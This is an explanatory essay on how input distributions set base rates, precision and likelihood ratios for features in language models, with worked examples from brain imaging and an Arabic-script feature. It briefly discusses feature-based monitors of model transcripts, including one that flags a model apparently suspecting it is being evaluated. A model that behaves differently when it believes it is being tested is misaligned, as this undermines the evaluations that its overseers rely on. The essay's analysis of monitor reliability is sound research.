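# Choosing the input distribution that sets base rates for a network component

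## What a base rate is and why a feature's selectivity depends on it

Researchers in interpretability, a branch of machine learning, study what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. They often find a part of the network that becomes active on texts about some subject, name the part after that subject, and then infer from its activity on a new text that the subject is present. The reliability of this inference depends on the texts as much as on the network, so the same part of an unchanged network can be a reliable sign of the subject in one collection of texts and a poor one in another.

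### Features, sparse autoencoders and labels

The networks are mostly transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a numerical representation of the text, and then assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and is sometimes less than one character. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the AI company Anthropic's study of a very small transformer, notes that a single Arabic letter often takes up two tokens.

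At each layer the transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. It would be convenient if every position in the list (every neuron) had one meaning, but many do not. One neuron in the small transformer responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, by giving each concept its own direction, that is, its own pattern of proportions across many neurons. A feature is such a direction, or any other unit inside the network, whose activation researchers treat as one signal. (Usage varies. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that many people prefer "latent" for the features that come out of a dictionary, because "feature" already has several meanings.)

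Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small auxiliary network that they train on the activations of the model under study. It rewrites a list of activations x as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f(x) is that feature's activation, which is zero or positive. Training penalises both the error in the sum and the total size of the activations, so nearly all activations are zero on any one token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. A feature fires on a token when its activation exceeds a stated threshold, often zero.

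An SAE numbers its features but does not name them. A feature's label is a short description of what it responds to, and nowadays a language model usually writes it after looking at examples. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) showed a language model ten documents on which a feature fired, with the firing tokens marked, and ten on which it did not. Sharkey and colleagues treat such descriptions as hypotheses until somebody has validated them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature whose existing label was third-person singular verbs, but texts written to fit that label failed to activate it. The feature turned out to respond to the word "Hates" in film titles. The label was wrong, though it was a reasonable guess from the examples because "Hates" is a third-person singular verb.

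### From a firing to a concept

Once a feature has a label, people use it to detect the labelled concept. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes picking out the features that are active in transcripts of worrying behaviour and using them to monitor other transcripts. The reasoning is that because the feature fired when the concept was present, the concept is present when the feature fires again.

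This is a reverse inference. The term comes from brain imaging. In the 2006 paper *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, Russell Poldrack complained of an "epidemic" of such inferences. Researchers would see activity in a brain region, recall earlier studies in which a certain mental process had activated it, and conclude that their own subjects were engaged in that process. As a deduction, the argument commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. It would be valid only if the region were active when, and only when, the process was going on. An observed activation can still make the process more probable, and Poldrack did not conclude that the practice was worthless. It is useful to work out how much more probable the activation makes the process.

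This requires a reference distribution, which is a population of inputs and how often each one occurs. Sorting the inputs by whether they contain the concept and whether the feature fires on them gives six quantities.

- The base rate is the share of all inputs that contain the concept.
- The firing rate is the share of all inputs on which the feature fires.
- The hit rate is the share of inputs containing the concept on which the feature fires. Statisticians call this sensitivity, and computer scientists call it recall.
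- The false-alarm rate is the share of inputs without the concept on which the feature fires anyway.
- Precision is the share of firings on which the concept is present.
- The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate.

The inputs may be tokens or whole texts, and the choice can greatly change the false-alarm rate. If a feature fires falsely on one token in a thousand, independently each time, it will fire falsely at least once in about 63% of thousand-token texts.

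Anyone making a reverse inference wants precision. Bayes' rule connects it to the other rates, and the rule is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p):

odds after a firing = odds before the firing × likelihood ratio

The rule comes from dividing the number of firings with the concept present by the number with it absent. The first number is proportional to the base rate times the hit rate, and the second is proportional to one minus the base rate, times the false-alarm rate.

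Suppose a feature has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Its likelihood ratio is 90, so a firing multiplies the odds that the target is present by 90. We can count its firings over two collections of 100,000 inputs each.

| | Concept in 10% of inputs | Concept in 0.1% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs with the concept | 10,000 | 100 |
| Firings on those inputs | 9,000 | 90 |
| Inputs without the concept | 90,000 | 99,900 |
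| Firings on those inputs | 900 | 999 |
| Precision | 9,000 of 9,900, or 91% | 90 of 1,089, or 8% |

After a firing, odds of 1 to 9 become 10 to 1 in the left-hand column, and odds of 1 to 999 become roughly 1 to 11 in the right-hand column. The feature has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate in both columns, so whether a firing should be believed changes only because the inputs differ.

Even where the concept is rare, the firing is strong evidence in one sense, because it raises the probability of the concept from 0.1% to 8%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* distinguishes incremental from total evidence with the example of a drug test that catches 95% of users and clears 90% of non-users. In a population where 3% of people use heroin, a positive result raises the probability that a random member is a user from 3% to about 23%. The result is strong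 incremental evidence because it raises the probability a lot, but the total evidence is still weak because the person is probably not a user. Likewise, when readers trust a label because the feature "responds strongly to the concept", the feature's firing can be strong incremental evidence for the concept while the total evidence remains weak.

The example also assumes that the hit rate and the false-alarm rate stay fixed. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* similarly advises treating a test's sensitivity and specificity as stable while its predictive values change with the prevalence of the disease, but it acknowledges that in practice sensitivity and specificity can also vary with the population. This variation is a serious problem for a feature, because its false-alarm rate is an average over every kind of input that lacks the concept, and a new population may contain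 many more of the kinds that activate it. Rates measured on one set of inputs therefore may not hold on another.

### A word with two meanings

Interpretability papers can use the word "specificity" differently from statisticians. In statistics, it is the share of inputs lacking the concept
 that leave the feature off, or one minus the false-alarm rate. Bricken et al. and Templeton et al. use it to mean precision, which is how often the concept is present when the feature is on.

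In the small transformer, Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script. Such text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, so the feature's precision was 81%. Its specificity in the statistician's sense must have been at least 99.97%, because even if the feature fired on every Arabic token, its false firings would amount to only about three in ten thousand tokens. Someone who mistook the 81% for specificity would infer a false-alarm rate of 19%, more than 600 times the true rate.

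The two published figures also give a likelihood ratio of roughly 3,300, since the feature's activation raises the odds of Arabic text from about 1 in 770 to about 4 to 1. Even with a ratio this high, precision would fall to about 30% in a corpus with a tenth as much Arabic and the same hit and false-alarm rates. Any rate reported for the feature also depends on the activation threshold. Precision was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where its activation exceeded 5.

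A feature with high precision can still have a low hit rate. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts resembling those on which a feature fired, and checked whether the feature fired on them. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 fired on at most half of their new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. A feature can therefore have a clear label and still miss most of what the label describes, in which case its failure to fire is only weak evidence that the input lacks what the label describes.

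### How common the concept is, and how often the feature fires

The term "base rate" is ambiguous, and the ambiguity goes back to Poldrack. In Poldrack's example of Bayes' theorem, it rains on 20% of days and is cloudy on 30%, and every rainy day is cloudy. The chance of rain given clouds is then 0.2/0.3, or 67%. Poldrack calls the 30% the base rate, since clouds are the evidence, and the 20% the prior. Many other writers would call the 20% the base rate. As defined above, the share of rainy days is the base rate and the share of cloudy days is the firing rate. Interpretability papers also use other names for the firing rate, such as "feature density" in Bricken and colleagues and "feature frequency" in Tian and colleagues.

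The two quantities are connected:

firing rate = base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

A concept's base rate and a feature's firing rate can differ widely. In the right-hand column of the invented example, the concept occurs in 0.1% of inputs, but the feature fires on 1.09% of them. An analyst who reported the firing rate as the concept's prevalence would overstate it by a factor of about eleven.

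The base rate and the firing rate both depend on which inputs are used. This is obvious for the base rate, since Arabic is more common in some datasets than in others. It is easier to forget for the firing rate, which looks like a property of the component. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example, although its detector is not an SAE feature. The method turns a model's activations into short written explanations, and the researchers counted how often these indicated that the model thought it was being evaluated. They did so on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks, and in under 1% of real conversations on the company's chat service. Both are correct firing rates for the same detector. We can't tell from these rates alone how much of the gap comes from the model suspecting a test more often and how much comes from the detector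 raising more false alarms on programming tasks, because the equation above has three unknowns on its right-hand side.

Researchers can also fix a firing rate by design, sometimes without mentioning it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests a feature's label on up to 50 examples where the feature fires and 50 random ones where it does not. This is a sensible way to compare labels, but it sets the firing rate at about one half. In the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, on average fewer than 300 of the 34 million features are active on a token, so the average feature fires on fewer than one token in 100,000. Precision on a balanced test is therefore a poor guide to precision on ordinary text.

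Selectivity also depends on the base rate. Poldrack defines it as activation specific to the process relative to the overall likelihood of activation across all tasks, which for a feature is the hit rate divided by the firing rate. The invented feature therefore has a selectivity of 9 where the concept is common and 83 where it is rare, so it looks far more selective on the inputs where most of its firings are wrong. Poldrack's own estimate came from BrainMap, a database of published imaging results. In it, 166 of 869 language comparisons and 199 of 2,353 others activated a region around Broca's area, long associated with speech, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.3. Activation raises the probability of language processing to 69% if the prior is 50%, but only to 45% if the prior is 27%, the share of language comparisons in the database. That share reflects which experiments scientists had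 chosen to run and publish, and the same difficulty came up in a later dispute over whether one brain region is selective for pain.

Someone who labels a feature in a language model can choose the reference distribution more freely than Poldrack could, because it is easy to run the model on more text. There are four main candidates. Pretraining text is the web pages, books and code from which the model first learned. Deployment traffic is what users and other programs send to the model, along with its replies. A curated probe set contains inputs that researchers write or select to test a hypothesis about the feature. Searched inputs are those that an optimiser or a deliberate search finds because they activate the feature strongly or contradict its label.

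## Deciding which question the base rate has to answer

The claim someone wants to make about the feature determines which of these four populations should supply the base rate. A 2015 dispute in brain imaging shows how much this choice can matter, because the two sides drew opposite conclusions from the same database.

### Pain in the anterior cingulate

The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC), a region near the midline of the brain, becomes active in studies of pain, conflict between responses, working memory and much else. In *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015) looked for the best single account of the region using Neurosynth, a database that links the brain locations active in 10,903 imaging studies to the words those studies use often. The words stand in for the mental processes under study. At eight points along the dACC,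 they compared "pain" with "executive", "conflict" and "salience". Activation was significantly associated with pain at seven points, with conflict at one, and with the other two terms at none. They concluded that pain was the only psychological phenomenon one could reliably infer from dACC activity.

Neurosynth's creator, Yarkoni (2015), disagreed in *Still not selective*, pointing out that "pain" occurs in only about 3.5% of the studies. With that prior, the probability that a study uses the word, given activation at some point in the brain, peaks at 15 to 20%, outside the dACC, and is no higher than 10% in most of the dACC. With a prior of 50%, the same data give 70 to 90%. The change in prior explains the whole gap. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, a likelihood ratio of 3 takes a prior of 3.5% to about 10% and a prior of 50% to 75%, while a ratio of 7 takes them to about 20% and 88%.

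Yarkoni and colleagues chose the 50% prior for the Neurosynth website because rare terms almost never come out as the most probable when the real frequencies are the priors. With those frequencies, the probability of "fear", which occurs in 2% of studies, never exceeds 5% in the dACC. Lieberman and Eisenberger knew about the 50% setting, and they warn that a figure of 0.82 does not mean an 82% chance. They ran their tests on Z-scores because small samples are less likely to inflate Z-scores than probabilities. A Z-score measures how surprising the data would be if a term and a location were unrelated.

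A Z-score does not depend on the prior, but it does not give the probability of pain. In most of the dACC, the word "motor" has lower Z-scores than "pain", yet Yarkoni finds that its probability given activation is substantially higher. Its base rate can explain this, since "motor" occurs in about 18% of studies. Even if activation there carried no information about movement, the probability of "motor" would stay at 18%, which is higher than that of "pain" after a rise from 3.5% to 10%.

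Wager, Atlas and colleagues, in *Pain in the ACC?*, checked the inference by hand. They found 647 studies reporting activation within 8 millimetres of one of the points identified as selective for pain, and read the titles and abstracts of the first 240. About 12% of these studies were about pain, and 50% were about cognition. The 12% is a direct estimate of precision, and it needs no separate prior because the sample already reflects how common each topic is in the literature.

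Part of the dispute was about the word "selective". Lieberman and Eisenberger answered Yarkoni's first criticisms by saying that they had meant it in a weak sense, in which pain is a more reliable source of dACC activation than the other terms of interest. In the strong sense, only pain would activate the region. Yarkoni objected that the weak sense lets researchers choose which terms to compare. Fear, reward and autonomic control also activate the dACC, so someone who left pain out of the comparison could call the region selective for fear. Lieberman and Eisenberger replied that fear and autonomic control belong with pain in one family of distress-related explanations. Yarkoni answered that the title of their paper names only pain.

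They did also search the whole database, and "pain" had the highest Z-score of any psychological term at six of the eight points. The comparison with "motor" shows why that ranking is not enough to tell us what activation indicates.

In terms of features, the choice of comparison terms determines the false-alarm rate. A rate calculated only from studies of executive control, conflict and salience omits most cases in which the dACC is active without pain. There are many such cases. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* cites a meta-analysis of over 3,500 studies in which the dACC was among the regions most often active across all kinds of tasks.

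Even the 3.5% is the wrong number for some purposes. It measures how often scientists write about pain, and people's brains may process pain far more or less often than that. Yarkoni allows that pain could be ten times as common in people's brains as in Neurosynth. Raising the prior to 35% would raise the result from 10% to about 62%, with the same likelihood ratio of 3. Nobody knows the right prior for a person in a scanner, and Yarkoni concludes, "No priors, no reverse inference." Someone studying a language model is better placed because they can count how often a concept occurs in a body of text, but they still have to choose which text to use.

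### The reference-class problem and the task

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference-class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, adapt Alan Hájek's 2007 definition. The problem arises when a case belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome has a different frequency in each. Suppose a feature labeled "threats" fires on a message in French about a video game, and the label is right for 70% of the feature's firings on French messages and 10% of its firings on messages about video games. Both figures are correct and apply to this message.

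One remedy, proposed by Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class with reliable data. Here that would be French messages about video games, but the sample may contain only four of them. Narrowing the class further leaves only the message itself, and then the frequency is what we wanted to find out.

Roth and Tolbert accept that this problem remains for a single case, but they argue that it shrinks over many predictions. If two models assign very different probabilities to many cases, those cases form a class of their own, and checking their outcomes will show that at least one model is wrong and how to improve it. A team that monitors a language model could do the same by reading a sample of the messages on which two estimates of a feature's precision disagree. However, the procedure assumes that the cases come from a fixed population, so it can improve an estimate within deployment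 traffic but gives no reason to prefer deployment traffic to pretraining text.

Florian Hutzler made a more practical proposal for brain imaging in a paper published online in 2013 and in print in 2014. Hutzler conditions the inference on the task the subjects are doing. Bayes' rule applies as before, but the base rate becomes the probability of the mental process in that task, and the hit and false-alarm rates come from that task as well.

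An invented example shows how this affects a feature labeled "medication doses". The first column repeats the rates from the rare-concept example above.

| | All traffic | Pharmacy questions | Recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.1% | 20% | 0.01% |
| Hit rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 5% | 8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 90 | 18 | 11 |
| Precision | 8% | 82% | 0.1% |

Pharmacy questions contain more weights and volumes that can set the feature off by mistake, but its precision on them is still ten times as high as in traffic overall, because they mention doses so often. Recipes are also full of quantities, and nearly every firing on them is false. Someone who knows that a message is a pharmacy question should use the precision for pharmacy questions, which is 82%.

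However, the 82% applies only to pharmacy questions. Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepts Hutzler's analysis but thinks it fits few of the inferences people actually make. Researchers seldom have earlier data from the same task, and they usually resort to reverse inference where they don't know what to expect. The same problem arises with language models. A deception monitor would be most valuable in tasks where nobody has yet recorded deception, and those tasks have no measured base rate or hit rate to condition on.

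Conditioning on the task can also make the feature redundant. If every message in a task mentions a dose, the base rate is already 100%, so the feature's firing adds no information about whether a message mentions one.

The philosopher Colin Klein thinks the narrowing is correct. He argues that brain regions contribute to many cognitive functions, so a description abstract enough to cover all of a region's work is unlikely to be interesting, and we should attribute functions to regions according to context. A feature would then get a label such as "doses, in pharmacy questions", which is more accurate than "doses" but can't be used in every context.

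### Four claims and the inputs they call for

Some claims about a feature have no base rate of this kind. In *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, Dethier asks whether the reasoning used for a randomly chosen patient's test result also applies to a general scientific hypothesis. Classical statisticians hold that it usually does not, because nobody drew the hypothesis at random from a population of hypotheses in which a known share are true. Many Bayesians reply that the hypothesis still needs a prior. On either view, the prevalence of a disease is not the prior for a general hypothesis about that disease.

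The claim "this message mentions a dose" is like a diagnosis of a randomly chosen patient, so the share of messages that mention doses is a premise of the inference. The claim "this feature represents doses" is like a general hypothesis. The choice of inputs still matters to it, but for a different reason, which depends on what "represents" means. Such a label can mean at least four different things.

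Someone monitoring a model usually needs to know what a particular firing indicates in the setting where it occurred. This requires measuring the component's precision on inputs from that setting. For a deployed model, those inputs are deployment traffic, from the same product and task if there are enough data. For someone filtering a pretraining corpus, they are the corpus itself.

A claim about *what training shaped the feature to do* is about the past, so its base rate should be measured on the training data, in the proportions used during training.

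To test a claim about *what the feature contributes to a given task*, researchers need inputs from that task and an intervention, such as removing the feature and seeing how the output changes. A probe set suits this purpose because researchers can vary one thing at a time. How common the task is in the world doesn't affect what the feature does in it.

Activation alone cannot establish such a contribution. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish the presence of information in a component from the network's use of it, and causal relevance from causal role. Interventions can also mislead. When researchers briefly silence one song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing suffers at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover. In language models, later components partly compensate for the removal of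 an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens). How much they compensate varies from input to input, so the measured contribution also depends on the inputs.

Finally, someone may want to know *what the feature could ever respond to*, regardless of how often such inputs occur. A single recipe that activates the feature refutes the claim that it responds only to medication doses, even if no user would ever write that recipe. Searching is the efficient way to find such a counterexample. A search that finds none is much weaker evidence, since it covers a tiny part of the possible inputs.

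| Claim | Inputs | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| What this firing indicates here | The inputs among which it occurred, often deployment traffic | Precision |
| What training shaped the feature to do | Pretraining text and any later training data | Its effect on the training objective |
| What it contributes to a given task | A probe set for that task | Change in output after an intervention |
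| What it could ever respond to | Searched inputs | Whether any counterexample exists |

In the pain dispute, Lieberman and Eisenberger set out to find the best general psychological account of the dACC, which is a question about its function, but they stated their answer as a claim about what someone can infer from its activity. Yarkoni's percentages are strong evidence against that claim. By themselves, they aren't evidence against the region having some special role in pain, because a part can have a function that explains only a small share of its activity. Wager and colleagues dispute the functional claim with different evidence, including recordings in which only a small minority of dACC neurons are related to pain.

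### Does the training data fix a feature's function?

Features are learned from pretraining text, so that text may seem the right place to find out what a feature is for, however anyone later wants to use it. The selected-effect theory of function, from the philosophy of biology, supports this view. It holds that hearts are for pumping blood, and not for making a thumping noise, because hearts persisted through the success of animals whose hearts pumped well and who therefore left more descendants. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) defends a historical definition of this kind and argues that non-historical definitions cannot deal properly with items that are unable to perform their functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a pineal gland that still has the function of secreting melatonin even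 though damage prevents it from doing so.

For a network, the argument would go like this.

1. A component's function is the effect for which a process of selection established or kept it.
2. Learning can be a process of selection, just as evolution can.
3. Training a network is learning of this sort, because it strengthens whatever reduces the error in predicting the next token.
4. Which effects reduce the error, and by how much in total, depends on what the training text contains and how often.
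5. Therefore the training text fixes the component's function, and the rates that reveal the function are rates on that text.

Treating learning as selection has respectable support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Papineau and Fred Dretske both appealed to learning, and Justin Garson argues that selection includes cases in which some things persist and others do not, even if nothing copies itself. A network needs a loose notion of selection like this, because training adjusts one set of weights in small steps and does not choose among rival networks. Still, the weights have their present values because of how earlier values affected the prediction error, which is the kind of historical explanation the account requires.

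The argument is less convincing for the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) than for a neuron or an attention head, which exists whether or not anyone trains an SAE. Training on text shaped the language model's weights, but a separate training run with a different objective produced the dictionary of features. Hu and colleagues observe that such features are not a unique decomposition of the model's activity. If two dictionaries divide the same activations along different directions, the language model's training history may not favour either one.

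The final step also ties function too closely to frequency. Selection depends on an item's useful effects, which may be rare. The function of a sperm cell is to fertilise an egg, but almost none do. Suppose a feature fires 1,000 times in a sample of pretraining text. In 900 cases the token is a comma and the firing doesn't affect the model's prediction. In the other 100 the text gives a medication dose and the firing makes the next token much easier to predict. The feature's precision for doses is 10%, but on a selected-effect account its function is to respond to doses. So even someone who accepts the rest of the argument should weight each firing by how much it improved the prediction, rather than infer the function from a plain count. If they measure that improvement on the finished model, the result is still an approximation, because selection took place during training.

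The main rival is the causal-role account, which goes back to a 1975 paper by Robert Cummins. It explains a system's complex activity by breaking it down into the activities of its parts. A part's function is its contribution to the activity being explained, regardless of the part's history. If the activity is answering pharmacy questions, the relevant inputs are pharmacy questions, even if the pretraining text contained few of them. This account is also easier to apply when developers release a model's weights without its training data, as they often do, because outsiders can then study causal roles directly but can only guess at the history of selection.

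Critics of the causal-role account say that it cannot account for malfunction. If a part's function is something it is actually disposed to do, the part cannot have a function it is unable to perform. Some defenders reply that biology can do without a naturalistic notion of malfunction. Others define abnormal functioning as statistically atypical functioning. Applying this statistical definition to a network feature still requires choosing an input distribution, because a response that is atypical in pretraining text may be routine in deployment.

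### Is an odd input an error?

This affects the rates themselves, because counting false alarms requires deciding what counts as false. Jerry Fodor raised the difficulty against a crude causal theory of mental content, on which a mental state represents cats if and only if cats always cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Joan, who sees a small fox and comes to believe that a cat is present. We want to say that Joan is mistaken, but on the crude theory the fox is now among the causes of the belief, so the belief must mean "a cat or a small fox is present", which is true. Every apparent error becomes part of the content in this way, and this is called the disjunction problem, after the "or".

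A researcher who finds a dose feature firing on a recipe must likewise decide whether the recipe is a false alarm or the label should have been "doses or cooking quantities". Widening the label raises the measured precision without changing the feature. A label that listed everything the feature had ever fired on would have 100% precision on the inputs used to make the list, but it would not help predict whether the feature fires on new ones. High precision is therefore poor evidence for a label that has been repeatedly widened to fit the same data.

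The selected-effect account offers a principled way to decide. Firing on recipes is part of the feature's function if it helped to predict recipes during training, and so helps explain why training produced the feature. Otherwise it is an error. This works only where the candidate descriptions fit different inputs in the training data. If every medication dose in the text was also a number followed by a unit, and every number followed by a unit was a medication dose, both descriptions account equally well for how the feature reduced error. The training history then gives no reason to prefer either, and firing on a new input that fits only one of them is neither clearly an error nor clearly a success.

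On the causal-role account, whether a feature's firing is a mistake depends on the task. Firing on a recipe is a mistake if the system is supposed to flag medical advice and the firing makes it flag the recipe. In a system that converts units, the same firing may be useful. On this account, there is no further fact about whether the feature itself was wrong. That is often good enough for engineering, because an engineer has a task in mind and can score the output.

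Someone who only wants to know what a feature's firing indicates can avoid most of this. They need to define the concept in advance, in words another person could apply to a message, and then count how often the concept is present when the feature fires. "Error" here means that their inference from the firing was wrong, regardless of the feature's function.

### A second training history

The argument from training data has so far assumed a single body of text. But developers fine-tune chat models after pretraining, on conversations and on feedback about their answers, and this can change when a feature fires. The model then has a second history of selection, with different data and a different objective. If pretraining shaped a feature to predict the text of medical leaflets, and fine-tuning then adapted it to trigger a warning to see a doctor, there are two answers to the question of what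 training shaped it to do.

Similarly, a penguin's flippers descend from forelimbs once selected for flight, but nobody thinks flying is their function now. Modern-history versions of the selected-effect account therefore define a trait's function by recent selection. Applied to a chat model, they would favour taking base rates from the fine-tuning data rather than the pretraining text.

But fine-tuning may never exercise many of the features, so those features have undergone no recent selection. One proposal in the biological literature is that a trait keeps its function through a period without variation as long as it remains useful. On that view, the relevant data could be fine-tuning conversations for one feature and pretraining text for another, and a researcher would have to find out which applies to each. Pooling the two sets of data does not help much, because weighting them by number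 of tokens lets pretraining dominate, weighting them by recency lets fine-tuning dominate, and the theory of functions provides no basis for choosing the weights.

A pluralist accepts more than one of these accounts. Millikan (2021) distinguishes proper functions, Millikan's historical kind, from Cummins functions, and treats both as apparently useful in biology. Defenders of historical functions do not object to analysing what the parts of a system contribute, as long as no one claims that this analysis explains malfunction. In interpretability, a single feature could likewise have the historical function of predicting drug leaflets, have the role of triggering safety warnings in a certain chat product, and fire mostly on recipes in that product's traffic.

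This seems right, but it means that "This feature is for doses" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the sense and the inputs. Two research groups whose labels look incompatible may both be correct, and evidence for a label in one sense doesn't automatically support it in another. Researchers have already seen an attention head's described role change with the inputs.

Pluralism also makes it easy to defend a label after it fails, which is much like Yarkoni's worry about the weak sense of "selective". If a dose feature turns out to fire mostly on recipes in deployment, the label's defenders can say they meant its function in pretraining. They can be held to the original claim only if they wrote down, before counting, what they meant by the label and which inputs would test it.

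## Measuring on pretraining text

Suppose a researcher has written down a feature's label and has chosen to test it on pretraining text. The measurement then goes as follows.

1. Draw tokens at random from the corpus. Tokens from one document resemble each other, so it is better to take a few from each of many documents. Bricken and colleagues displayed their features on 100 million tokens, with only ten from any one context (the stretch of text that the model reads at once).
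2. Run the model on each token together with the text before it, and record the feature's activation.
3. Decide whether the concept is present at each token, without looking at the activation. A rule can do this if the concept is easy to define. Otherwise a language model can act as judge.
4. Group the firings by strength and calculate precision within each group.
5. Take the tokens where the concept is present and calculate the hit rate.

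### The Arabic-script feature

The Arabic feature in the small transformer is still the clearest example of the method, partly because Bricken and colleagues used one corpus for every step. They trained the transformer on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection, and used the Pile again to train the SAE and count firings. They chose it over Anthropic's internal data so that others could reproduce the work.

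Arabic also suits a rule. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, keeps Arabic script in blocks of its own. The researchers scored a string s by how much more probable it is in Arabic text than in the corpus as a whole, log[P(s | Arabic) / P(s)]. By Bayes' rule, P(s | Arabic) equals P(Arabic | s) × P(s) / P(Arabic), so P(s) cancels and the score becomes

log[P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic)]

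The researchers set P(Arabic | s) to 1 if every character is Arabic and to one in ten billion otherwise. With Arabic at 0.13% of tokens, a wholly Arabic string scores about 6.6 (in natural logarithms) and a string with any non-Arabic character scores about −16, so a cut-off at zero separates them. For tokens that are only part of a character, they used the share of sampled occurrences that belonged to Arabic script. Each token gets the best score of any string that ends with it, so an English word earlier in the passage does not lower an Arabic token's score.

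The base rate of 0.13% and the precision of 81% give the likelihood ratio without any need for the hit rate or the false-alarm rate:

likelihood ratio = odds after a firing ÷ odds before = (0.81 / 0.19) ÷ (0.0013 / 0.9987) ≈ 3,300

Rounding in the published figures leaves room for anything between about 3,050 and 3,520. The same calculation works for firings of a given strength.

| Activation | Precision | Likelihood ratio |
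|---|---|---|
| Barely above zero | 25% | about 260 |
| Any firing | 81% | about 3,300 |
| Above 5 | 98% | about 38,000 |

The last ratio is the least certain, since it would be 30,000 at a precision of 97.5% and 50,000 at 98.5%. Treating the feature as either on or off means using a ratio of 3,300 for every firing, which is about 13 times too high for the weakest firings and too low for the strongest by nearly the same factor.

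The hit rate is harder to estimate. Bricken and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between the feature's activation and the script score over 40 million tokens, about 52,000 of which should be Arabic. This correlation depends on both precision and hit rate. If both signals were yes-or-no and rare, it would be close to the square root of the product of precision and hit rate. With a precision of 0.81, the hit rate would then be 0.74² / 0.81, or about 68%. This is only a rough estimate because the feature's activation is not a yes-or-no signal.

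Some of the misses occur because the model's representation of Arabic script is spread over several features. In a random sample of text, the feature failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the", and another Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. Where a character takes up two tokens, the feature usually fires on the second, and yet another feature fires on the first. Inferring that a token is *not* Arabic therefore requires checking all of these features. The miss rate also depends on whether it is measured per token or per sentence, since a feature that misses prefixes and half-characters will probably still fire somewhere in almost any Arabic sentence.

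The researchers also trained a second transformer from a different random starting point and found a matching feature, whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the Arabic feature in the first. The Arabic feature is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But both transformers were trained on the Pile, so the match is not evidence about the rates on another corpus.

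### Errors in deciding whether the concept is present

Any mistake in step 3 gets counted as a mistake by the feature. For example, the Arabic rule treats punctuation shared with other scripts as non-Arabic, so if the feature fires on a full stop inside an Arabic sentence, that counts as a false positive. The true precision may be somewhat higher than 81% as a result.

The rules for two other features in the same study erred in opposite directions. The DNA rule accepted only strings made of the letters A, T, C and G, so it rejected sequences such as "TGG AGT", which contains a space. When the researchers examined a sample of tokens where feature and rule disagreed, the feature had correctly indicated DNA in all but two cases. For base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, the correlation between feature and rule was only 0.38. Bricken and colleagues attributed most of this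 to the rule being too broad, since it also accepted hexadecimal strings, for which the model has a separate feature.

Reading the disagreements is therefore worthwhile, but a researcher who then corrects the rule should test it on a fresh sample of tokens to avoid widening the label to fit the data.

Most concepts, such as Bricken and colleagues' example of text about fantasy games, have no such rule, so a language model has to judge. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe two cheap ways to do this. In "detection", the judge sees a label and a set of short texts and picks the texts where it expects the feature to fire. In "fuzzing", some tokens in the texts are marked, and the judge decides whether the marks are in the right places. Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection costs about $590 for 100,000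 features, at 100 texts each, with an open model as the judge. Over 81 labels, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.59 for detection and 0.69 for fuzzing, which is respectable but leaves plenty of disagreement.

Precision and recall are easy to confuse in such scores, because Paulo and colleagues treat the label as a classifier that predicts when the feature fires. The label's recall is the share of firings that it fits, which is the feature's precision. The label's precision is the feature's hit rate.

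They score each label on 100 texts where the feature fires and 100 where it does not, although they note that it fires in less than 0.01% of the relevant texts. If the firings are a fair sample, this mixture does not bias the feature's precision, which depends only on the firings. The hit rate is biased, however, because the concept may also be present in a small share of the enormous number of texts where the feature does not fire, and a sample of 100 is far too small to measure that share.

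A judge's false positives matter most when the concept is rare. Suppose a judge never misses Arabic but wrongly reports it on 1% of other tokens. The measured precision barely changes, from 81% to 81.2%, but the measured base rate rises from 0.13% to 1.13%. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from about 3,300 to about 380, which understates the evidence by a factor of nearly nine. For rare concepts, it is safer to take the precision from the judge and the base rate from another source, or to have people check a sample of the judge's positive answers.

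### Top examples and the rest of the range

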